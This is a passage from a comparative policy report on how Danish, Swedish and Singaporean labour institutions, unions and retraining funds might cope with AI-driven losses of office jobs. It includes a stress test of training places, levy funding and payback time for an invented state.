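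## Graduates and professionals whom the institutions may not represent

When an accounts department shrinks because the firm does not replace people who leave, the firm has no retrenchment to report and the union has no layoffs to negotiate. There is no notice period in which an adviser could help, and the graduate who would have filled the vacancy does not know about it.

The funding also doesn't account for jobs that companies leave unfilled. If a Swedish company decides not to replace two accountants who each earned SEK 45,000 a month, it saves about SEK 1.1 million a year in salaries. At a fee of 0.3% of the wage bill, it also pays its job security council about SEK 3,200 a year less.

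### Who has a collective agreement

Sweden has few formal gaps in representation. Collective agreements cover 88% of employees, according to Ljunglöf's *Kollektivavtalstäckning och arbetsmarknadens organisationer 2025*, a report from the national mediation agency. The OECD average is 33.6%. White-collar workers are also more likely than manual workers to belong to a union, at 73% against 54%.

In Sweden's private sector, 76% of white-collar workers have a collective agreement, compared with 90% of manual workers. More than half of the white-collar workers without one work in either information and communication or law and accounting. At companies with fewer than ten staff, only 30% of white-collar workers have an agreement. In Denmark, the whole hiring shortfall among early AI adopters came from small firms. If Swedish firms behave similarly, jobs will disappear first at small firms, where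 the institutions are weakest.

For Denmark, Høgedahl and Esbjerg (2025), in *Kollektiv overenskomstdækning i Danmark*, used a survey that asked workers whether they had an agreement.

| Share with a collective agreement | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 69% | 88% |
| Aged 18–24 | 54% | 87% (private sector) |
| Higher education | 64% (long degrees) | 77% (private sector, two years or more) |
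| Information and communication | 43% | 52% of men, 55% of women |
| Law, accounting and similar business services | 31% | 62% of men, 57% of women |
| Finance and insurance | 77% | 73% of men, 82% of women |
| Public administration | 97% | 100% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because the Swedish figures come mostly from employers, while the Danish ones depend on what workers believe. Almost a quarter of Danes aged 18 to 24 didn't know. Denmark's employers' confederation puts the national figure at 82%. The Danish figure for business services is based on 207 answers, so it could be off by about six points either way.

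Sweden's high figure for young people is a poor guide to graduates, because more than 80% of privately employed Swedes aged 18 to 24 do manual jobs. Most future office workers are still studying at that age. Among white-collar workers, 41% of those under 25 belong to a union, compared with 82% of those in their late fifties.

Danish professionals often join a union but negotiate their pay alone. *Organisationsgrad på det danske arbejdsmarked* (Ibsen and Arnholtz, 2026) puts union density at 68%, or 51.9% without the alternative unions, which seldom negotiate collective agreements. The paper doesn't separate office staff from manual workers. Graduates' unions have grown strongly since 2008, and the engineers' union now has over 120,000 members. Yet many graduates in private companies have no collective agreement, often because they expect to get a better deal by themselves. They therefore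 lack the competence funds that come with one.

Singapore's National Trades Union Congress (NTUC) had more than 1.4 million members in April 2025, according to Rashid (2025). That is roughly two in five workers there. But anyone can join individually, even if their employer doesn't recognise a union, so membership is a poor guide to who is covered by a collective agreement. Professionals, managers, executives and technicians made up 64.2% of the workforce in 2025, up from about 53% a decade earlier, as Ng (2026) reports in *NTUC’s first job security chief has two worries*. Since 2015, unions for rank-and-file staff have been able to take up an individual executive's dispute over dismissal or retrenchment pay. NTUC handled more than 3,900 retrenchment and termination cases for professionals and managers in 2025, according to Malay Mail. This helps people who have just lost a job, but it isn't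 bargaining on behalf of a profession. Ng Chee Meng has told union leaders that NTUC must do better at representing professionals, young people and platform workers.

### People who have no job to lose

Denmark offers the most support to people who have never worked. A graduate who joins an unemployment insurance fund within two weeks of finishing a degree can draw a reduced benefit for up to a year.

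A Swedish graduate with no work history gets no unemployment insurance benefit. Basic transition support requires a year of work in the past two years, and the study grant requires eight years of work. The graduate can get only a small allowance for joining a state programme, or means-tested social assistance. Only 9% of unemployed Swedes under 25 belong to a union, so few have a union to take complaints to.

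Singapore's jobseeker allowance also requires recent work. Training credit starts at age 25, and conversion programmes normally don't accept people until two years after they graduate. But the state subsidises traineeships, which paid up to S$2,400 a month when they opened to graduates in 2025. Unemployment among workers under 30 rose from 5.8% in December 2025 to 6.2% in March 2026, though the manpower ministry thinks students moving between vacation jobs explain much of the rise among the youngest.

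Freelancers may lose work to AI before employees do, since a client can switch to software without dismissing anybody. An analyst who loses four of her six clients gets no notice or severance pay. Danish and Swedish freelancers can insure themselves against unemployment, but they normally have to close or suspend their business before they can draw benefits.

Foreign professionals who lose their jobs in Singapore usually have 30 days to find another employer before they must leave. Their employers pay the training levy for them, but course subsidies go to citizens and permanent residents. Foreign staff who leave drop out of the unemployment figures, so Singapore can appear to have absorbed a shock when some of the people affected have left the country. In Sweden, the problem has more to do with insecure work. Among foreign-born employees, 64% of those with permanent jobs belong to a union,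 but only 33% of those on fixed-term contracts do.

### How AI could weaken white-collar bargaining

Even when professionals have a collective agreement, it may do less for them than for other workers. The Danish labour researcher Mark Friis Hau argues this in *Kompetencer, tempo og fordeling* (2026), starting from how Danish employers set pay. In the main private bargaining area, about 20% of the workforce has fixed rates, mostly in transport, slaughterhouses and cleaning. Another 60% has a minimum rate, with the rest of the pay settled at the workplace. The remaining 20% or so, typically salaried staff such as lawyers, engineers and IT specialists, has agreements with no set wage rate. Their pay depends entirely on what each can negotiate with the employer.

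AI could make that harder. In experiments with writing, customer service, programming and legal work, inexperienced people produced 30% to 50% more with a chatbot, while experienced people often gained little on routine tasks. If a novice with a chatbot can nearly match an expert, the expert has a weaker claim to higher pay, and the employer has less reason to fund courses that turn novices into experts. Hau adds that employers who merely expect this may already cut back on hiring and training.

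Suppose a novice accountant can check 5 files a day and an expert 10.

| | Novice | Expert | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Routine files, where AI helps novices most | 7.5 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Complex files, where AI helps experts most | 4.5 | 14 | 9.5 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, AI reduces what an employer gains from turning a novice into an expert by 30% on routine files and almost doubles it on complex files.

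Hau also worries about speed. Danish labour rules have authority because employers and unions negotiated them, and negotiation takes time. If AI seems unstoppable, anyone who insists on negotiating looks like an obstacle. In a 2023 position paper, the Confederation of Danish Industry presented a choice between clinging to old ways and embracing change. Hau thinks such urgency is partly a sales pitch. He suggests temporary agreements and time-limited trials, with compulsory renegotiation afterwards.

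Local pay bargaining has been Denmark's main way of turning higher productivity into higher wages. If it weakens, productivity gains will have to be shared at a higher level, through sector agreements or legislation. A committee at our logistics company can argue about the time its own staff save, but it has no claim on the profits of the software's owner.

### Does the argument hold up?

Hau's account of the technology is already out of date. He wrote that current models couldn't carry out ordinary work processes on their own, but the best public model now completes about two in five freelance projects to a professional's standard. The experiments he relies on gave people a chatbot as an assistant. When an AI agent does the whole project, whether the employer still needs novices or experts matters more than the gap between them.

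The speed of AI improvement is more than a marketing claim. METR found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the length would double ten times in three years, the term of most Danish private sector agreements from 2025. Danish unions and employers can negotiate quickly, as they did when they agreed the pandemic wage subsidy over a weekend. But everyone could see that emergency, and the state paid most of the cost.

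Employment data fit the first part of the argument badly. Danish occupations exposed to AI now have fewer young workers and more workers over 50. If chatbots let novices match experts, employers should instead be replacing expensive older staff with cheaper young staff. Neither of the large Danish studies found a change in pay. A more likely explanation is that AI does the novice's work while the expert checks it.

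Hau writes that on complex tasks, experienced people may gain a great deal while novices do worse, because novices lack the judgement to catch the AI's mistakes. That would give employers a reason to keep funding training. It wouldn't help unions much, because a senior accountant whose output has risen by 40% can get a pay rise without one. Graduates would still struggle to get the practice that made the seniors valuable. Hau compares this to American law firms sending routine work to India, after which entry-level posts disappeared and new lawyers found it harder to gain the experience that senior posts required. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong raised the same worry in October, according to CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder* (2026).

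*Negotiating a new Swedish model*, a history of the agreement behind Sweden's TRR, gives some support to Hau's broader claim that training rights depend on bargaining power. The unions at first wanted the agreement to protect jobs and invest in skills before layoffs. When power shifted towards employers, they had to give up those aims, though they kept and extended the income protection. AI was not a factor, but a weaker union would probably lose the same things again.

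### When the state wants the savings

A government that mediates between employers and unions is also a large employer. Denmark's public sector has about 30% of the country's jobs. In its 2026 programme, the government promises that a "massive" effort on AI will free at least 30,000 full-time public-sector posts, roughly 3% of the sector's total. *30.000 årsværk* (2026), a critical commentary in the left-wing newspaper Arbejderen, objects that the government set the number before showing which systems would deliver it, at what cost, or whether quality would suffer.

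Officially, the posts become available for other work. This could help absorb displaced workers, because Danish industry expects the health service to be short of 25,000 full-time staff by 2030. But a caseworker whose post disappears would need retraining to become a nurse, and the state has been cutting its spending on courses for the unemployed.

The easiest way to reach the target without dismissals is to leave vacancies unfilled. Collective agreements cover nearly everyone in public administration, but they don't protect a graduate whom the municipality doesn't hire. Unions could even make unfilled vacancies more likely by agreeing to protect existing staff during the rollout.

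Sweden has a milder version of the problem. Fransson and Kjellberg (2026) report complaints that the government invited only employers to some expert groups on legislation outside labour policy. The government also gave the tripartite labour court less money than the court says it needs, and the court suspended a substantial part of its work between November 2025 and January 2026.

### Singapore's unions and the ruling party

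Singapore's union congress grew out of the unions that sided with the People's Action Party (PAP) when the labour movement split in 1961. The PAP has governed throughout, and the union chief is one of its members of parliament. *Singapore Faces a Tougher Storm, But Will Not Leave Any Worker Behind*, an article in the party's magazine, Petir, describes the 2026 May Day rally, at which the prime minister and the union chief both presented the Tripartite Jobs Council.

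Defenders of this closeness say it speeds up decisions. The government announced the merger of its jobs and skills agencies and completed it on 1 July. Union members could get help paying for AI subscriptions from the day of the rally. More independent unions haven't always done better. Danish unions had no part in the 2025 job centre agreement, and Sweden's LO accepted the reform a year after its white-collar counterparts signed it.

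But these quick decisions suited both sides. In May the union chief asked for a higher income ceiling on the jobseeker allowance, which would cost more, and in late November the government was still considering changes to the scheme. An independent union might have campaigned in public over those six months, or made its cooperation on AI conditional on a higher ceiling, though the government might have ignored it. Singapore has no independent union congress for comparison, so the effect of the tie is hard to measure. The tie probably matters most to professionals who earn more than the ceiling, because they need the unions to press for something the government is reluctant to fund.

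### What the unions are asking for

The Danish union confederation FH set up a panel of ten workers, Lønmodtagernes AI-panel, which made five recommendations in *Lønmodtagernes blik på AI og betydningen for fremtidens arbejdsliv* (2025). The panel wants workplaces to plan their use of AI jointly, spend the time it saves on better working conditions, and use AI to strengthen people's skills. It also wants more cooperation between occupations and wider access to AI.

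The panel included a teacher, a nurse, a lorry driver, a bank adviser and a musician. It had no engineer, lawyer or accountant in private practice, partly because most graduates' unions belong to a different confederation. No member was out of work. Nearly all its proposals are for people who already have an employer, although it asked for easier retraining and free access to AI for people without a job, for instance at libraries.

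Hau points out that the panel treats the gains from AI as spare time for each workplace to allocate, and gives employers no incentive to share them. Existing rules don't fill this gap. Danish employees can insist that management discuss an AI system with them and answer questions on the record. Where a firm uses algorithms to monitor staff, the relevant agreement lets representatives influence how it does so but gives them very little say over whether it does, according to the panel's report.

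The employers' paper is no better on this. It proposes that the state provide DKK 200 million for skills, with 160 million to retrain people displaced by AI and 40 million to train existing staff, but it never mentions pay bargaining.

Singapore's unions are dealing more directly with the graduates' problem. Caryn Lim, the first job security chief of the union congress (NTUC), says her two main concerns are graduates and professionals over 50. NTUC's *What workers want from Budget 2027* (2026) describes three consultations on AI that the congress held in October. Participants wanted courses with a clear link to vacancies, and rules that require companies to tell applicants when AI is screening them, check the AI for bias and have a person review important decisions. They also suggested 12-month apprenticeships for skills-based jobs, with a mentor and a portfolio or referral at the end. These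 are not final demands, and nearly 60 union leaders met on 19 November to work on the proposals, according to NTUC's *Union leaders call for better support* (2026).

Apprenticeships would do the most for graduates, because they replace the practice that junior jobs used to provide. If the state paid 70% of a S$2,400 monthly allowance, a 12-month place would cost it about S$20,000, or S$20 million for a thousand graduates, which is affordable. By comparison, the union youth wing's scholarship scheme has 150 places this year, according to CNA's *NTUC ramping up early career support for graduating youths amid AI shifts* (2026).

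Firms may use apprentices instead of hiring graduates on full pay. One parent said at the October consultations that their daughter had worked full time for a year and a half as an "intern", on far less than a full salary. A subsidy would make that arrangement even cheaper unless the state paid only firms whose total graduate hiring, including apprentices, had grown. Singapore could check this from employers' savings contributions. But a good apprenticeship doesn't help if the firm has no need for a junior accountant when it ends.

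The other proposals would leave larger gaps. Rules on AI screening make competition for jobs fairer but don't add jobs. None of these proposals does much for freelancers who lose clients or foreign professionals who have 30 days to find another employer. A designer who took part in the consultations had lost a job just before reaching the qualifying age for mid-career support. Lau's plan to remove some age limits might fix that case, but it would still leave out people who were never hired.

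## A stress test of places, money and time

A small state that closed those gaps and offered retraining to everyone who lost an office job, whatever their age, pay or contract, could still run out of training places or money. The new jobs also might not last long enough to justify the cost. Arithmetic for an invented state gives a rough idea of when each problem would arise.

The state has about as many workers as Denmark and, for convenience, pays them in Singapore dollars.

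| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 3 million | Assumed |
| Office jobs exposed to AI | 1.2 million | Assumed |
| Training places | 30,000 a year | Assumed |
| Average pay | S$60,000 a year | Assumed |
| Cost of retraining one person for a year, including some income support | S$30,000 | Assumed |
| Levy on pay | 1% | Assumed |
| Share of displaced workers who find work without retraining | 60% or 30% | Assumed |
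| GDP | S$300 billion | Assumed, with wages at 60% of GDP |
| Pay gain from retraining | 6% | Sourced: Singapore's job conversion programme |

### Places

If AI eliminates 5% of the office jobs in a year, 60,000 people lose their jobs. If 60% of them find work unaided, the other 24,000 need a place.

| Office jobs lost in a year | People displaced | Need a place if 60% find work unaided | Need a place if 30% do |
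|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 4,800 | 8,400 |
| 5% | 60,000 | 24,000 | 42,000 |
| 15% | 180,000 | 72,000 | 126,000 |

If 60% of people who lose their jobs find work unaided, the number who need places exceeds the number available only in the 15% case, by 42,000 people a year. If 30% do, there is a shortfall even in the 5% case, of 12,000. Places start to run short when about 6% of office jobs are lost each year at the 60% rate, and under 4% at the 30% rate.

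The 60% is plausible for ordinary times, because it lies between the shares of Singapore's retrenched workers who find a new job within six months and within a year. In Sweden, Kammarkollegiet found that about 20% of people who started transition support were unemployed 12 months later, despite an adviser's help. The 30% is a guess for a time when every logistics company is cutting its accounts department at once.

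Some of the 30,000 places would already be taken when the shock began. At this year's rate of retrenchments in Singapore, the invented state would have about 22,000 layoffs a year. Sweden's figure is similar. The number of people starting transition support there rose from 37,019 in 2023 to 44,341 in 2024, and the 2024 number is equivalent to about 25,000 in a workforce of 3 million. If 40% of the 22,000 need a place, they take about 9,000 and leave 21,000. If the layoffs caused by AI are additional, the 5% case needs about 3,000 more places than remain, even when 60% find work unaided.

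Sweden's vocational colleges had 104,600 applicants for 33,400 places in 2025, according to Statistics Sweden's *Applicants and students in higher vocational education 2025* (2026). The number of places was down from 34,700 a year earlier. Sweden's labour force is about 5.3 million, so the same ratio of places to workers would give the invented state about 19,000 places. Universities and adult education add more, but most of their students are not displaced workers. Singapore's conversion programme took on roughly 3,000 people a year between 2017 and 2022. So 30,000 places for displaced office workers alone is a generous assumption.

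Places are also slow to add. In April 2025 the Swedish public employment service had to draw up a plan for getting more people into its own training courses. *Plan för arbetet med att öka antalet deltagare i arbetsmarknadsutbildning* (Öster and Ström, 2025) describes difficulties that had lasted several years. Reorganisation can reduce capacity for a while. According to the OECD's *Reforms of active labour market policies to meet evolving labour market needs* (2026), big reforms can disrupt services for several years, and Finland's employment services were short of staff and money in the first year after they moved to municipalities in January 2025. Denmark is in the middle of a big reform now. The Danish Ministry of Employment's agreement cuts courses and ends the state's coordination of adult and continuing training for jobseekers, so nobody above the municipalities would be responsible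 for moving places to where a shock had hit.

Officials are another bottleneck. Swedes who applied for the transition study grant waited an average of 227 days for a decision in 2024 and 81 days in 2025, according to *Årsredovisning 2025* from CSN, the student finance agency. CSN shortened the wait with extra money, simpler rules and better software. A person still decides every case, whereas software decides about half of the applications for ordinary student aid. CSN expects waits to lengthen again from 2026 because the funding for its caseworkers is uncertain.

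People still in the queue at the end of one year also carry over into the next. Suppose AI eliminates 15% of the remaining office jobs each year and 60% of the people affected find work without help. The other 40% join the queue, and none of them find work without help.

| Year | Office jobs at the start | New people needing a place | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200,000 | 72,000 | 42,000 |
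| 2 | 1,020,000 | 61,000 | 73,000 |
| 3 | 867,000 | 52,000 | 95,000 |

Someone at the back of the queue at the end of the first year waits about 17 months for a place and then studies for a year, so they miss the two-year test of absorption before they start applying for jobs.

### Money

Let *t* be the levy rate, *w* average pay and *c* the cost of retraining one person. If a share *x* of the workforce is in retraining, the rest pay *tw* each, so the fund receives *tw*(1 − *x*) per worker in the state and spends *cx*. The two are equal when

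*x* = *tw* / (*tw* + *c*).

A 1% levy on S$60,000 is S$600, so *x* is 600 / 30,600, or about 2% of the workforce. That is 59,000 people a year, nearly twice the number of places, so places would run out well before money. The fund would run short only if the state lost about 12% of its office jobs in a year, or 7% if just 30% of people found work unaided.

With a levy of about 0.5% of pay, places and money would run out at the same time. Real levies are lower. Sweden's TRR charges 0.40% in 2026, according to *Avgifter och premier för år 2026* (2026), a circular from the food industry employers' association Livsmedelsföretagen. The state refunds 0.15 percentage points of that, though companies outside the employers' confederation pay 0.80%.

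Until 2008, Singapore's levy was 1%, but employers paid nothing for anyone earning more than S$2,000 a month, according to GoBusiness' *About SDL*. Since then it has covered everybody at 0.25%, and the ceiling on the pay it applies to hasn't changed in 18 years. The employer of an accountant on S$6,500 a month therefore pays only about 0.17% of the accountant's salary, or S$135 a year. Without the ceiling, the employer would pay S$195.

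Denmark pays for most of its retraining out of taxes. In 2022 it spent 0.23% of GDP on training and 1.51% on active labour market policy as a whole, according to OECD figures in JILPT's *データブック国際労働比較2026* (2026), a Japanese handbook of labour statistics. More than half of the 1.51% went on sheltered jobs and rehabilitation, mainly for people who can't work normally, so a government couldn't simply redirect it to retraining accountants. Sweden spent 0.06% of GDP on training. The OECD average is about 0.1%, and Sweden's training budget is among those that have shrunk most, according to TUAC's *Time to activate labour market policies* (2025).

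| Source of money, applied to the invented state | S$ per worker a year | People it could retrain a year | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy of 1% (assumed) | 600 | 59,000 | 2.0% |
| Fee at the rate of Sweden's TRR | 240 | 24,000 | 0.8% |
| Public training at Denmark's share of GDP | 230 | 23,000 | 0.8% |
| Levy on Singapore's rules | 135 | 13,000 | 0.4% |
| Public training at Sweden's share of GDP | 60 | 6,000 | 0.2% |

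These comparisons are rough. TRR's fee buys advisers, short courses and income supplements, not a year at college, and others already have claims on the Danish money. Singapore adds far more from its budget than the levy raises. Sweden's figure predates the transition study grant, now the country's main way of paying for mid-career study. Swedish employers pay a separate labour market contribution of 2.64% of pay, according to Skatteverket, the tax agency, but most of this goes towards unemployment benefit.

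The grant also provides a check on the assumed cost. According to CSN's *Studiestödet 2025*, the grant pays up to SEK 5,580 a week for at most 44 full-time weeks, or about SEK 245,000. Recipients had earned SEK 448,900 a year on average, so a full grant costs about 55% of a year's pay. That is close to the 50% in the invented state, but it doesn't include the cost of the colleges. The average recipient drew less than half of the full grant, since many study part time or for only part of the year.

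In Sweden, money arrived faster than the system could use it. The grant's budget was SEK 4,877 million in 2025, but CSN paid out only SEK 2.3 billion, including loans, to 20,900 people. The government's budget bill for 2025, *Prop. 2024/25:1 Utgiftsområde 15*, provisionally allocated SEK 7,751 million for 2027, and CSN has since asked for SEK 2,420 million for that year in its *Budgetunderlag 2027–2029* (2026). From 2024 to 2025, the grant's budget rose by about 70%, while the number of vocational college places fell by 4%.

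### Time

A 6% gain on S$60,000 is S$3,600 a year, so it takes 8.3 years to repay S$30,000. If AI takes over the new job sooner than that, the retraining will have cost more than it earned. Our 42-year-old accountant would finish a year's course at 43 and break even at about 51.

This calculation may overstate the return on retraining. Singapore's trade ministry followed participants' pay for only about five years, so the last three years of gains are a projection. In the American programme for people who lost their jobs to imports, the gains shrank to nothing over ten years. If Singapore's gains shrank steadily to nothing over the same period, they would total about S$18,000 and never repay the cost. The government takes longer to break even than society as a whole, because it gets back only the tax on the extra pay. If the gains last and it collects 30% of the extra pay, it needs 28 years.

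This calculation may also be too harsh, since it ignores the chance of having a job. Participants in the Singaporean programme were about four percentage points more likely to be in work than the comparison group. At S$60,000 a year in pay, that is worth an average of S$2,400 a year, which together with the pay gain would shorten the payback to five years. The case for training is stronger if workers would otherwise be unemployed for much longer. A course that gets someone back to work a year earlier produces S$60,000 in pay, twice its cost, even if the job then lasts only a year or two. But this holds only if nobody else would have taken the job, and in a fast shock somebody usually would.

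### Changing the assumptions

General taxation would solve most of the money problem for a while. In the worst case in the places table, retraining 126,000 people costs S$3.8 billion, or 1.3% of GDP. The OECD's 2026 survey of Denmark puts government revenue at 51.8% of GDP in 2024 and spending at 47.3%, a surplus more than three times that share. Denmark's government also has net financial assets worth 23.5% of GDP. A country with finances like these could pay, but the survey recommends finding savings in public employment services because defence and an ageing population will need more money.

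The queue would be the bigger expense. Benefits at 60% of previous pay would cost S$36,000 a year for each person waiting, more than the course. Benefits for the 95,000 people in the queue after three years would cost S$3.4 billion a year, on top of the S$900 million for those in training.

How much a reserve helps depends on the size of the levy that funds it. A levy on Singapore's rules would raise about S$405 million a year in the invented state. If ordinary layoffs fill 9,000 places, those places cost S$270 million and leave S$135 million to save. Ten years of such savings would last about nine months in the 15% case, assuming there were places to spend them on. A 1% levy could save over S$1.5 billion in a single calm year, enough to cover the fund's shortfall in that case for almost four years. But a fund with 30,000 places can spend only S$900 million a year on them, so past a certain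 point the money would do more good spent on teachers' salaries before the shock.

Shorter courses add more places than any amount of money could. If a course took three months and cost S$7,500, the same classrooms could take 120,000 people a year, and demand would exceed places only in the worst case, by 6,000. But such a course would have to raise pay by 1.5% to repay its cost in the same 8.3 years. Singapore's short modules raised pay by 0.8%, and at that rate repayment would take almost 16 years. Short Danish courses did much better for people whose old jobs could be moved abroad. So short courses are probably worth using for job changes that don't need a new qualification, unlike a move from accounting to nursing.

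Place-and-train needs few classrooms because the employer does much of the teaching. Paying 90% of a S$60,000 salary for six months costs S$27,000, about as much as the year's course. The number of employers willing to take part limits the scheme, and fewer are likely to be willing when many firms are cutting staff. In Sweden in the 1990s, every 100 subsidised jobs replaced 60 to 70 ordinary ones. At that rate, the state would pay S$68,000 to S$90,000 for each additional job. The scheme might work well for a few thousand people a year but badly for 70,000.

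### What fails first, and which statistic would show it

The ranking below starts with the failure that would come soonest and be hardest to fix.

| Rank | What runs out | When it fails in the invented state | Official statistic to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vacancies | At a 5% loss of office jobs, once fewer than half of those displaced find work unaided | Share of laid-off workers in a new job within six months, by occupation |
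| 2 | Places | At a loss of about 6% a year, or under 4% if only 30% find work unaided | Applicants per place, and days from application to decision |
| 3 | Time | When AI takes over the new job within about eight years | Pay and occupation of retrained workers five years later |
| 4 | Money | At a loss of about 12% a year, or 7% if only 30% find work unaided | The fund's spending as a share of its income |

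Vacancies come first because, when they are scarce, more people need a training place and more of those who finish a course can't find work. Singapore's six-month re-employment rate has fallen to about 55%, not far above the 50% at which places run out in the 5% case. Job losses are much lower than in that case for now, equivalent to under 2% of the invented state's office jobs. If retrenchments rose sharply and the re-employment rate kept falling, Singapore would quickly be in trouble.

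Sweden's vocational colleges already have three applicants for every place, so a rise in that ratio would mean less than a rise in applications from recently laid-off people. The share of study grant applications that CSN decides before the course starts is a better gauge. It rose from 25% in the October 2024 round to 63% in the April 2025 round, and a fall would mean the system was becoming overloaded again. National totals can also hide local overload. After the battery maker Northvolt went bankrupt, more people started transition support in the northern town of Skellefteå than anywhere except Sweden's three largest cities.

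Failures that emerge over time would be the hardest to notice. Singapore's figure for conversion participants who stay in work covers only 24 months, far less time than it takes to repay the costs. It would also count an accountant who retrained as a data analyst and then went back to accounting. All three countries hold payroll or savings records that they could use to follow retrained workers for longer.

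Money runs out last only if the state is willing to use general taxation or a levy much larger than today's. A state relying only on a levy like Singapore's would run out of money before places, at a loss of about 3% of office jobs a year. In Sweden, an early sign of financial strain would be a rise in the fee that employers pay to TRR. The fee has already risen from 0.3% to 0.40%, although the councils have also had more to pay for since the 2022 reform.

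The most widely reported figures would be among the last to change. Sweden's registered unemployment fell from 7.1% to 6.8% over 2025, according to the public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen (2026), whose monthly figures show about 104,000 newly reported vacancies in February. Neither figure shows whether employers are hiring accountants. In the invented state, a queue of 42,000 people would add only 1.4 percentage points to unemployment. If firms made half of a 5% cut by not replacing people who left, layoff statistics would show only 30,000 of the 60,000 jobs cut.

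Some of the best data also arrive late. Kammarkollegiet's follow-up came out in February 2026 with provisional figures up to June 2025 and final ones only up to December 2023. Vacancy counts appear within weeks, and the employment service could publish them by occupation. A training centre may need a year to find good teachers, so a government would have to start hiring them when vacancies for accountants began to fall, before a queue formed.
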